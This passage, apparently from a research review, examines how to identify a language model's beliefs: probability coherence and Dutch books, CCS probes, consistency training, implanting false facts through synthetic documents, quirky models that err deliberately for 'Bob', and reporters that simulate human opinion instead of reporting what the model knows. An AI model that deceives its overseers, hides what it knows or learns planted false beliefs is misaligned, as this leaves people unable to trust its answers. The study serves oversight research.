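Qwen's next-word probabilities reject both halves of about 41% of the pairs, and stretching the probabilities can't repair this. Subtracting a shared bias wouldn't fully repair it either, because the average gap was 0.48 for one label and only about 0.11 for another. But the same model errs in the opposite direction when it writes out its probabilities. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how one extracts a probability, not from the model's underlying judgment. Their sample is small, and they used only one wording of each negation, so some of the gap may be due to sensitivity to wording.

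Andrews and Sarkar use a more general measure. If we treat a probability of 0.8 as a price of 0.8 for a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true, a trader can exploit the model in the table above. The trader sells it half a bet on "Yes" and half a bet on "No" for 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Exactly one of the half-bets pays out 0.5, so the trader makes 0.1 whatever the truth is. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the smallest change that makes the probabilities coherent, measured by the probability that has to move most. Here, both must move by 0.1, to 0.7 and 0.3.

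The researchers asked 15 models about a stock's next-day return, using 100 pairs of stock and date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be formed from them, using a separate session for each event. In one case, a model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the two combined 0.8167, when coherence requires 0.7833. Average guaranteed profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

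The more coherent models also tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But this correlation is across different models, and more capable models may be better at both coherence and forecasting. It is not evidence that the most consistent feature *within* a model is the most accurate one.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain its incoherence. Context has a much larger effect. Telling the model that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning made its forecasts significantly less coherent, while asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly found that stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue, but that probabilities from separate conversations often broke the axioms.

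This contrast is a problem for CCS, because the model processes the two texts in a contrast pair separately and so can't adjust one answer to fit the other. The contrast also suggests that some of the coherence people see in a dialogue is produced during the dialogue, as the model fits new answers to its earlier ones.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) explains how incoherence across contexts could arise. Suppose that half of the training text comes from an author who asserts some claim and half from an author who denies it, and that their styles differ. If 80% of the texts in one style are by the author who asserts the claim, a model that predicts text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in that style and, by symmetry, 0.2 in the other. More data or a larger model wouldn't remove the difference, because both probabilities are correct predictions of the text.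 This is a convincing account of the model's outputs, but it shows less about belief, since a model could predict both authors correctly and still represent its own view of the claim somewhere else.

### Are internal probabilities more coherent?

Probes can be more accurate than a model's outputs, and some researchers took this to mean that models lie. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for other explanations in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They trained probes on correct labels and sorted the disagreements between probe and output by how confident each was. Only cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong could suggest deception, and these were common on just one of three datasets.

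Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreements between the probe and the outputs mainly to different pathways for making predictions, not to an intention to give wrong answers. The outputs were often confident where the probe was appropriately uncertain, but on other questions the outputs were right and the probe was wrong. On science exam questions, GPT-J's outputs were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate. A weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%, so each contained information the other lacked.

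Disagreements can be much larger than this. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a probe trained to recognize valid statements was 89.8% accurate on trials where the model's own answers scored 50.0%. Signals inside the model can also differ from each other. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy is almost at right angles to the direction behind the confidence a model expresses in words. If a model has several loosely connected signals like these, contradictions in one don't show that the others are inconsistent, but they do make it less clear which signal should count as the belief.

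In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) checked the internal signals of 12 models directly. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers used labels to train probes that give each statement a probability of being true, false or neither, and did the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". They then checked whether the probabilities for x, for P and for the conditional could all come from one coherent set.

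At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements passed exactly, but most needed only a small adjustment. The median was 1.5 percentage points per probability for statements about the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for the meanings of words. The strict pass rate makes the models look worse than they are, partly because it depends on a particular three-valued logic. In that logic, "Given x, P" can't be more probable than P alone, although in ordinary probability theory learning x can make P more probable. The probabilities are also the probes' estimates, and Dies and colleagues caution against treating them as direct observations of what the model believes.

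The difference between cities and medicine may matter more than the overall figures. Jev's violations of the negation rule also fell from 0.142 for its least confident answers to 0.018 for its most confident ones. In Dragonevskiy's tests, Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but comparisons of mountains and rivers gave median guaranteed profits of 0.43 and 0.48. Qwen3.8-27B is an exception, since its next-word probabilities were no more coherent where it was confident. Still, the pattern suggests that beliefs are least likely to pass a consistency test on hard questions, where people most want to use the test.

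### Why greater capability may not fix it

Farquhar and colleagues don't expect even a much more capable model to be free of such problems. They point out that even approximating the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign is at least NP-hard, which means no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every problem. They suspect it would be easier to build a superintelligence that could gain a decisive strategic advantage than one with a mostly coherent Bayesian picture of the world.

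This argument is about the worst case, and it isn't an excuse for breaking the negation rule, which requires only that two numbers add up to one. Dragonevskiy makes the distinction precise by limiting each Dutch book to a fixed number of statements with a simple logical relation between them. Checking for Dutch books of this limited size takes a manageable amount of time, but checking for full coherence is NP-complete. A capable model could therefore be coherent about negations and short arguments while contradicting itself over long chains of reasoning.

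This creates a trade-off for anyone trying to identify a model's beliefs. Each rule of logic they add to exclude rival candidates is another rule the model's actual beliefs might break. Staying consistent is also difficult mainly for beliefs that involve uncertainty. A dogmatist who is certain that one particular possible world is the real one can easily stay consistent by looking up each basic sentence in that world and working out the compounds.

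Real models may be coherent simply because they are nearly certain of their answers. On most of Dragonevskiy's checks, the profit a bettor could guarantee against Qwen2.5-7B was nearly zero, but the model was also nearly certain of almost every answer. A smaller model in the same family was less coherent but gave more moderate probabilities. The larger model's better score is at least partly the result of overconfidence.

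### Does training for consistency make answers more accurate?

If a model's beliefs are too inconsistent to pass a consistency test, one could train the model until they pass. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for more training of this kind, though not specifically to find beliefs. Ordinary training judges each answer separately, and they want it to also reward sets of answers that are consistent with each other. For example, a model should give the same factual answer whatever opinion the user expresses.

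There is a mathematical argument that coherence improves accuracy. If we measure error by the sum of the squared distances from the truth, moving from the incoherent pair 0.8 and 0.4 to the nearest coherent pair, 0.7 and 0.3, reduces the error whichever answer is right.

| Probabilities for "Yes" and "No" | Error if "Yes" is right | Error if "No" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
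| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The same holds for any incoherent set of probabilities. But the gain here is only 0.02, and the preferred answer stays the same, even if it was wrong. The argument also assumes that training moves the probabilities to the *nearest* coherent set, but every coherent set of answers, true or false, satisfies a penalty on incoherence equally well, including 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1.

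Which consistent set of beliefs training produces can depend on where the model starts. In one popular method, the model answers a problem many times and gets a reward for each answer that agrees with the majority. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that this tends to make the model settle on its initial majority answer. A model that initially gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time can become perfectly consistent by always giving the wrong one. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to describe their own behavior correctly, shows that training can also resolve a conflict in either direction. When a model's stated rule didn't match its behavior, training could make the model refuse a request or relax the rule to allow it.

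Pres and colleagues recognize the problem. They mention models that avoid contradicting themselves by becoming uselessly cautious, and they recommend combining consistency with ordinary training objectives. They also cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in models used as test cases for such flaws. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) cites the same work for the broader claim that consistency training can reinforce misalignment a model already has.

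Dragonevskiy's experiments are especially useful because they measured both accuracy and coherence. In the first, a control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned only from facts with known answers. A second version learned from the same facts, but training also penalized it by the profit that simple Dutch books could make from it. These books combined bets on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. The second experiment added what Dragonevskiy calls an anchor, which used the statements in the Dutch books whose truth value was known and penalized probabilities far from the truth. The table gives averages over four runs for the first experiment and ten for the second. The reasoning questions required the model to combine comparisons such as "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C".

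| Training | Guaranteed profit on negations | Accuracy on new facts (%) | Accuracy on reasoning questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55.3 | 72.0 |
| First experiment: facts only | 0.331 | 86.2 | 95.0 |
| First experiment: facts and consistency | 0.003 | 78.9 | 70.4 |
| Second experiment: facts only | 0.282 | 83.2 | 94.0 |
| Second experiment: facts, consistency and anchor | 0.0015 | 84.8 | 91.4 |

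On average, consistency training without the anchor almost eliminated contradictions between statements and their negations, but accuracy was lower than with facts alone. One run had almost no contradictions and was as accurate as the control, while two others did no better than chance on the reasoning questions. Dragonevskiy identified two ways in which runs collapsed. The model could give every statement a probability of 0.5, or it could give extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but were no longer connected to the truth. The count of coherent labelings gives reason to worry about the second outcome.

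With the anchor, the average loss of accuracy mostly disappeared. The anchor may not be the only reason, because the second experiment also used a weaker consistency penalty in its main version and kept the best checkpoint from each run, judged partly by accuracy. Even with the anchor, one of four runs in a later test on Qwen2.5-7B fell to 51.3% accuracy on facts, although a few further runs with different settings avoided this. The work has had no outside peer review, and its preregistered criteria exist only in the project's own files.

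The anchor consists of correct labels, so it works directly only on statements whose truth people already know. On questions nobody can check, consistency training might extend the model's accuracy from the anchored statements, or it might make the model's mistakes more consistent with each other.

These experiments penalized and measured inconsistency in the probabilities of the model's answers, whereas CCS searches its activations. The answers could become consistent while the belief feature stays inconsistent. If the belief feature becomes more consistent, the features for what various personas would say may too, since the model has learned to keep its answers consistent in general. Running CCS on the same model before and after consistency training, on questions where a persona disagrees with the model, would show whether the belief feature becomes more consistent relative to the persona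 features.

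## What else could identify a model's beliefs where humans cannot check the answers?

A consistency test lets many features through, and it may reject the model's actual belief if that belief is slightly incoherent. But logic isn't the only evidence available. Researchers can also look at what the model does with a feature, compare the feature with answers people already know, or prefer features that are simple to read. Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence one of four requirements for a belief-like representation, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

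- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, most of the beliefs that researchers read from the representation are true.
- *Coherence*: the beliefs roughly obey logic or probability theory, survive rewording, and extend to compound sentences.
- *Uniformity*: one way of reading the representation works across subjects. A direction that means "true" for geography and "false" for arithmetic fails this requirement.
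- *Use*: the model relies on the representation to work out its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein's case for accuracy can be compared to learning an unknown language from a speaker. The learner has to assume that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, because otherwise nothing connects her words to the world, but doesn't have to assume that she is right about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking for *reasonable* beliefs instead, since a model that learned from misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods, but rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test.

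Accuracy therefore applies only to settled questions, and on those questions many properties coincide with truth. Two of their examples are "true and easily verifiable online" and "believed by most Westerners". Coherence helps a little to distinguish such properties from truth. Nobody can verify whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, so a feature for easily verifiable truths would reject both claims and break the negation rule. A feature for what most Westerners believe could still be coherent wherever most Westerners have an opinion.

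Uniformity would justify applying a probe to subjects nobody can check. But researchers can confirm uniformity only on subjects they can check, and a feature that tracks human opinion might be just as uniform. The remaining requirement, use, is the only one that concerns the feature's role in the model and not just which sentences it marks as true.

### Changing a feature and watching what happens

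Researchers can easily test whether a model uses a feature when they know what the feature should do. For example, a model predicts "are" after the word "People". If the model uses a feature that marks "People" as plural, then changing that feature to singular should make it predict "is" instead.

Truth is harder to test this way. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction in a model's activations that might represent truth and asked the model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true. They shifted the activations along this direction from the true side to the false side and compared the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". If the answers reliably get worse, the model was probably using the direction.

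An edit like this can rule out features that are present in the activations but have no effect, which may include many of the odd combinations that probes can read. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the feature it reads has an effect. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a probe that did about equally well at finding correct answers on hard questions. One of them subtracts the average activations of false examples from those of true ones, and the directions it found had far more influence on the model's output than the directions from the other.

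However, the Paris experiment doesn't distinguish a belief from a plan to say "True", because editing either would change the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a less direct test, in which the model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, the direction they used for the edit influences its practical reasoning as well as its true-or-false answers.

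A human simulator could still pass this test. If a model imitates human advice, its recommendation depends on its representation of what people think about umbrellas, so editing that representation would change the recommendation too. Distinguishing the model's beliefs from its representation of human opinion requires a task where the truth and people's opinion have different effects. In the SmartVault, one could edit the feature that supposedly represents the theft and have the predictor forecast what a newly installed camera will show next week. That forecast should depend on the model's own belief about the diamond, not on people's mistaken opinion today.

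People can run this test without knowing whether the diamond is there, so it could work on questions that they can't check. But the belief must have some consequence that people can recognize. If the tampering would never show up in any observation, the test has nothing to measure. People also need to know roughly what the model is trying to do because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker but lead them to say opposite things.

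The result may also not hold throughout a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues, whose truth probes reversed during long conversations, also found that pushing activations along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A direction that controls the model's answers at the start might have a different effect twenty messages later.

### Beliefs that researchers put there

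A detector scored by accuracy gets no credit for finding a false belief. One way around this is to give a model a false belief and see whether the detector finds it, which requires some assurance that the model really has the belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a political event after the model's training data ended. Others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

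- Prompting tells the model that the fact is true. They wrote 20 prompts for each fact, as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best.
- Mechanistic editing makes small, targeted changes to the weights that seem to store the fact.
- Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, along with the same number of ordinary web pages.

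They then measured how deep each belief went. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. They also pressured the model, for instance by telling it to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", or by having a second model argue against the false fact for four turns.

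Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on documents used the facts and mostly defended them, except the most absurd ones. Letting the trained models reason for longer made almost no difference.

Slocum and colleagues also applied an ordinary truth probe, trained on unrelated general knowledge. In both the document-trained and the prompted models, it classified most of the falsehoods as true and the real facts as false. But the prompted models gave up many of the same falsehoods under pressure, so the probe may partly measure what a model is treating as true for the moment rather than what it believes.

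The result also seems to conflict with the role-play experiments, where a prompt hardly changed the truth scores. This may be because the prompts differ. Telling a model that it is Darwin gives it a character, whereas Slocum and colleagues' prompts contain detailed claims about the world.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents while showing the relevant false fact in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to take facts placed there seriously. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from prompting an ordinary model, but unlike beliefs from document training, they did not hold up under repeated challenges.

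*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* adapted these depth tests to personas and found that the truth probe's scores changed more in models that used the persona's false beliefs more often in later reasoning. Models that had learned from 300 answers in character used those beliefs 34.5% of the time, compared with 70% after the more thorough character training and 82% for the model that had become broadly malicious. The malicious model, however, was tested on a different set of false statements.

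Slocum and colleagues then used a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. For each fact, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true from false, labeling the implanted falsehoods as false, and then tested it on that fact. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five false but conceivable events from before then.

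The falsehoods that the probe missed look like successful implants, but detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a fact. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have used features for how normal a text is. It also used features for hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may have treated some implanted facts as suppositions.

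Sometimes a model may have no single belief to detect. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognized it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A detector could report that the model believes the law or that it doesn't, and either result would match only one of these behaviors.

Implanted beliefs are useful here because researchers can test a detector on them without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but researchers could train a model on documents stating that it is, then check whether the detector reports that belief. The model would have learned this belief from sentences, though. A belief it inferred from data nobody understands could take a quite different form, so passing this test wouldn't show that the detector can find it.

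### Labels on the questions people can check

People know the answers to many questions, and using those answers as labels can help identify a model's beliefs. To test how much such labels help where people cannot check the answers, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each one answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and makes systematic errors when the name Bob appears. With Bob in the prompt, the addition models accept a sum if its first digit is one too high, and the capitals models accept a city if it is the largest in its region.

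The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people have checked the easy answers and the model gives wrong answers to questions they can't check. To score a probe, they used AUROC, where chance is 0.5, and calculated

share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

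The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 (the floor), and a probe trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87 (the ceiling), so the best method recovered about three quarters of the gap between them.

| Probe | Training questions | Share of gap recovered on Bob's hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 75 |
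| Labels, difference of averages | Alice's easy ones | 69 |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54 |
| PCA | Alice's easy ones | 54 |
| PCA | all | 36 |
| CCS | all | 15 |

When the test changed the name but not the difficulty, the best method recovered 89%. These models still contain information about the right answer when they give Bob's wrong one, and a modest set of labels is enough to find most of it.

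The main attraction of unsupervised search is that it can learn from the hard questions themselves, but the last two rows show that CCS and PCA both did much worse when trained on them. One plausible reason is that the full set mixes Alice's prompts with Bob's, which adds another prominent difference for the search to pick up. CCS and PCA did have the advantage of rarely following the model's output when the name changed. Probes trained with labels sometimes followed it, mostly in the later layers, where the model may be preparing its answer.

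Mallen and colleagues note that a probe trained on Alice's questions could learn either the correct answer or what the model is about to say, because these are the same for Alice. Bob's questions distinguish the two. One weakness of this comparison is that several of the question sets are about what the character thinks, as in "Does Bob think that this city is in the Northern hemisphere?" If Bob is wrong about the city, his answer is still the right reply to that question, and the model isn't saying anything it represents as false.

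Stability across prompts also doesn't single out the truth. Probes that learned Bob's answers from Bob's prompts didn't switch to the model's output when applied to Alice's prompts, so Bob's rule seems to be readable from those prompts too. That makes sense, since a model can detect that a city is the largest in its region whoever is asking. The labels ruled out Bob's rule as an interpretation of the other probes, because Bob gets easy questions wrong as well.

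A human simulator wouldn't make that mistake, since it agrees with people on every question they can label. The quirky models contain no such simulator. A harder test would have Bob answer easy questions correctly and make only human errors on hard ones. Labels on easy questions would then fit Alice and Bob equally well, and the model and training method would determine which of them the probe matched. It isn't obvious that the probe would match Alice, since Canavan and colleagues' probes, trained on easy comparisons of numbers, matched political leaning better than factual correctness on political claims.

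Mallen and colleagues also tried detecting anomalies instead of looking for the answer. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, learned the normal pattern, and flagged questions whose outputs deviated from it. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The detector might simply react to the name, which always differs between the two groups. But it did better where the model had learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it mostly detected the change in behavior.

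Detecting when a model works in an unfamiliar way could be valuable where humans cannot check its answers, because it doesn't require knowing the correct ones. But a model might work in an unfamiliar way because it is lying, because it has switched characters, or because the question is new, and detection alone would not show which. It would also miss a model that had been simulating human opinion all along, including on the easy questions, because nothing would look unusual.

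### Reinterpreting the words

Simplicity might exclude the remaining rivals if labels can't exclude them all. The argument for this has a precedent in the philosophy of language. Around 1980, Hilary Putnam argued that the truth of our sentences can't determine what our words refer to, because other assignments of meanings would make the same sentences true.

Suppose the diamond is in the vault and the thief is outside. Let "the diamond" refer to the thief, "the thief" refer to the diamond, and "is in the vault" apply to whatever is outside. "The diamond is in the vault" is still true, because the thief is outside, and "The thief is not in the vault" is still true, because the diamond is not outside. We can reinterpret a whole language this way by shuffling which objects its words refer to and adjusting every predicate to match.

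Putnam's argument goes further than shuffling. Suppose the thief has taken the diamond to a warehouse, but people still say that it is in the vault. Their sentence is true if "the vault" refers to the warehouse. This may make other sentences false, so their words may need reinterpreting too. But Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in standard (first-order) logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and if the world contains enough things, we can build such an interpretation from them. Consistent answers are therefore true under *some* interpretation, even if they are false under the usual one.

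One reply is that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this is just another sentence, and that "cause" can be reinterpreted too. David Lewis replied in 1984 that the constraint on interpretation is a fact about which interpretations are eligible, rather than one of the sentences we accept. Some properties are more natural than others, as being green is more natural than being green until 2030 and blue afterwards. On his view, the correct interpretation best combines making our sentences true with assigning natural properties to our words.

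An online essay on ELK applies an argument like Putnam's to reporters. People train the reporter to translate the predictor's internal state into English and reward it for answers they consider right. The reporter could earn that reward with a scrambled dictionary, in which "diamond" stands for the predictor's representation of something else, chosen so that the answers people consider right come out true. According to the essay, truth in this sense is easy to achieve. Such a reporter is an honest translator by its own dictionary, but its answers are no more useful than a human simulator's.

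The flips in the second theorem of Farquhar and colleagues similarly reinterpret the probe's output separately for each question, which a consistency check can't detect. Lewis's reply suggests penalizing the flips for being unnatural. For a language model, naturalness can be partly measured by how simple the probe is. A single direction that works on thousands of new questions is simpler than a probe that needs a list of exceptions. Researchers impose this restriction on the probe from outside, so it isn't a sentence that the reporter could reinterpret.

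The effect of a simplicity requirement depends on what has to be simple. The essay describes a reporter that works out what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation to make that true. Each interpretation may be very complicated, but the procedure for producing them could be short, so penalizing the procedure's length might not rule out this reporter. A fixed linear probe can't run such a procedure, but it could read human opinion if the model already represents it. Burns and Christiano both recognized that this may be as simple as reading the model's belief.

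Simplicity rules out the bizarre rivals but not the familiar ones. It has the advantage of not needing humans to check the answers, but it may select the human simulator where the model represents a situation using concepts that people don't have.

The essay proposes having the reporter learn from people who study how networks work. These experts would explain parts of the predictor, from small to large, and follow each representation from when it first appears in training. The history helps because structure alone can be ambiguous. For example, the same diagram could show a planetary system or an atom. The experts might be able to establish that a circuit tracks thefts even if they don't know whether a theft has occurred. But the reporter would also learn any mistakes they make, and the approach requires much better tools than they have for large models.

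A correct translation can also leave out what matters. In the essay's example, a vault contains jade in 1763, a century before anyone knew that "jade" covers two minerals. A process turns one mineral into the other, and people later learn that only the first was worth protecting. The honest answer to "Is the jade still there?" is "yes". The essay suggests that a good reporter should add a warning when its answer depends on distinctions people haven't made.

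### Raising the alarm whenever any feature disagrees

For some purposes, researchers may not need to know which truth-like feature is the model's belief. The commenter who suggested rejecting a plan if any consistent and salient feature marks it as bad also gave a formula. For a plan x,

badness(x) = the highest consistency of any probe p with p(x) ≠ p(obviously good plans).

Under this method, we reject a new plan if a highly consistent probe can put it in a different group from some plans that everyone knows are good. Training can search for this probe directly, so nobody has to list all the candidate probes first.

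If the search can find the model's belief, this works even for bad plans that look perfect to people, at the cost of some false alarms. If the rival features make independent errors and each of them wrongly marks 1% of harmless plans as bad, the total depends heavily on how many there are:

| Rival features | Harmless plans rejected (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 26 |
| 500 | 99 |

With three rivals, the alarms would be a small drawback compared with the gain in safety. If there were hundreds of personas, as some critics of CCS expect, the alarm would go off almost every time and people would learn nothing from it. Real rivals would share many of their errors, which would make alarms less frequent, but how much less is hard to guess.

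A more immediate problem is that the probe only has to disagree about one plan. Flipping a single answer does not make a probe less consistent, as the theorems on CCS show, and a linear probe with thousands of dimensions can easily fit one exception. Without a further restriction, the search could find a consistent probe that disagrees about any given plan. The commenter therefore also proposed using simplicity or salience to exclude uninteresting probes.

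That restriction brings back the difficulty the method was supposed to avoid, because setting a sensible threshold for salience requires some idea of how salient beliefs are on questions nobody can check. A low threshold rejects nearly every plan, but the model's belief may fall below a high one, and then the method can approve a plan that the model represents as a disaster. An incoherent belief could similarly fall below the threshold for consistency.

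The commenter also suggested using the score to choose plans, by searching for those with good predicted outcomes and low badness. This seems riskier than using the score as an alarm, because a powerful search would favor plans that the belief probe gets wrong, which are the plans where the protection is needed.

### What would change the critics' minds

In the post about their critique of CCS, Farquhar and colleagues name three developments that would make them substantially more optimistic about finding knowledge through consistency:

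- a demonstration, from the workings of the model, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates
- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to identify the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a search has found

They thought it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently, but they had tried and failed to think of a consistency property that would exploit this.

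Several later results bear on whether the model stores its own knowledge differently. In the role-play experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, the direction that separated what Darwin would accept from what he would reject was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe still identified true answers while the model played a flat-earther. The hypothetical-scenario features that Slocum and colleagues found are also tentative evidence that models represent supposing something differently from accepting it.

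The conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied are the main evidence on the other side. In one of them, the model read a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, its representation of which answers were factual began to swing back and forth. If the model kept its own view separate from the speakers' views, the readings from a good probe for that view should have stayed steady. The probe may have been tracking the current speaker, or the model may have no settled view on consciousness. In the main conversations, the reversals appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as factuality could be read at all, and persisted in later layers, so choosing a different layer probably wouldn't help.

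Training can also shift the direction that represents a model's own view. In the role-play experiments, the truth directions of the malicious model and the original had a cosine of about 0.58, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. Despite this shift, the original probe still detected the change in the malicious model's scores.

On balance, the evidence suggests that models keep their own knowledge somewhat separate from the knowledge they simulate for a character when a short prompt assigns the character, and much less so when a long conversation draws them into the role. None of this evidence quite amounts to the demonstration Farquhar and colleagues asked for, which would have to show, from the model's workings, how it writes the two kinds of information and what it uses each for. A probe shows only that the two kinds can be read along different directions. Intervention experiments could provide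 the demonstration. For example, editing the persona direction should change what Darwin says but not the model's out-of-character advice, and editing the truth direction should change that advice.

The loss seems less promising. No loss built only from logical rules can meet the requirement, because a coherent persona satisfies the same rules. The loss would need something from outside logic, such as a term that rewards a feature for affecting the model's decisions across many different tasks. Mallen and colleagues found by experiment that CCS and PCA tended to ignore the difference between Alice and Bob, but the loss itself gives no reason to expect this.

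There has been more progress on checking whether a search has found the right thing, because researchers now build models that contain a secret the researchers already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word did not appear in the prompt or the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. Both ordinary questioning and methods that read the model's activations recovered the word.

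This is encouraging, but it's an easier problem than finding a belief. The researchers already knew the word, so they could recognize success, and they had no rival word to rule out, whereas a search for a model's beliefs has to rule out human opinion. A harder test could use implanted facts. Researchers could train a model on some falsehoods presented as plain facts and others presented only as the firm opinions of a named character, with the same number of documents for each. A method that reported only the first group as the model's beliefs would have distinguished the model's own view from a simulated one without using accuracy as a guide. If it also worked for implanted claims that nobody can check, the remaining question would be whether it works for beliefs that the model formed on its own.
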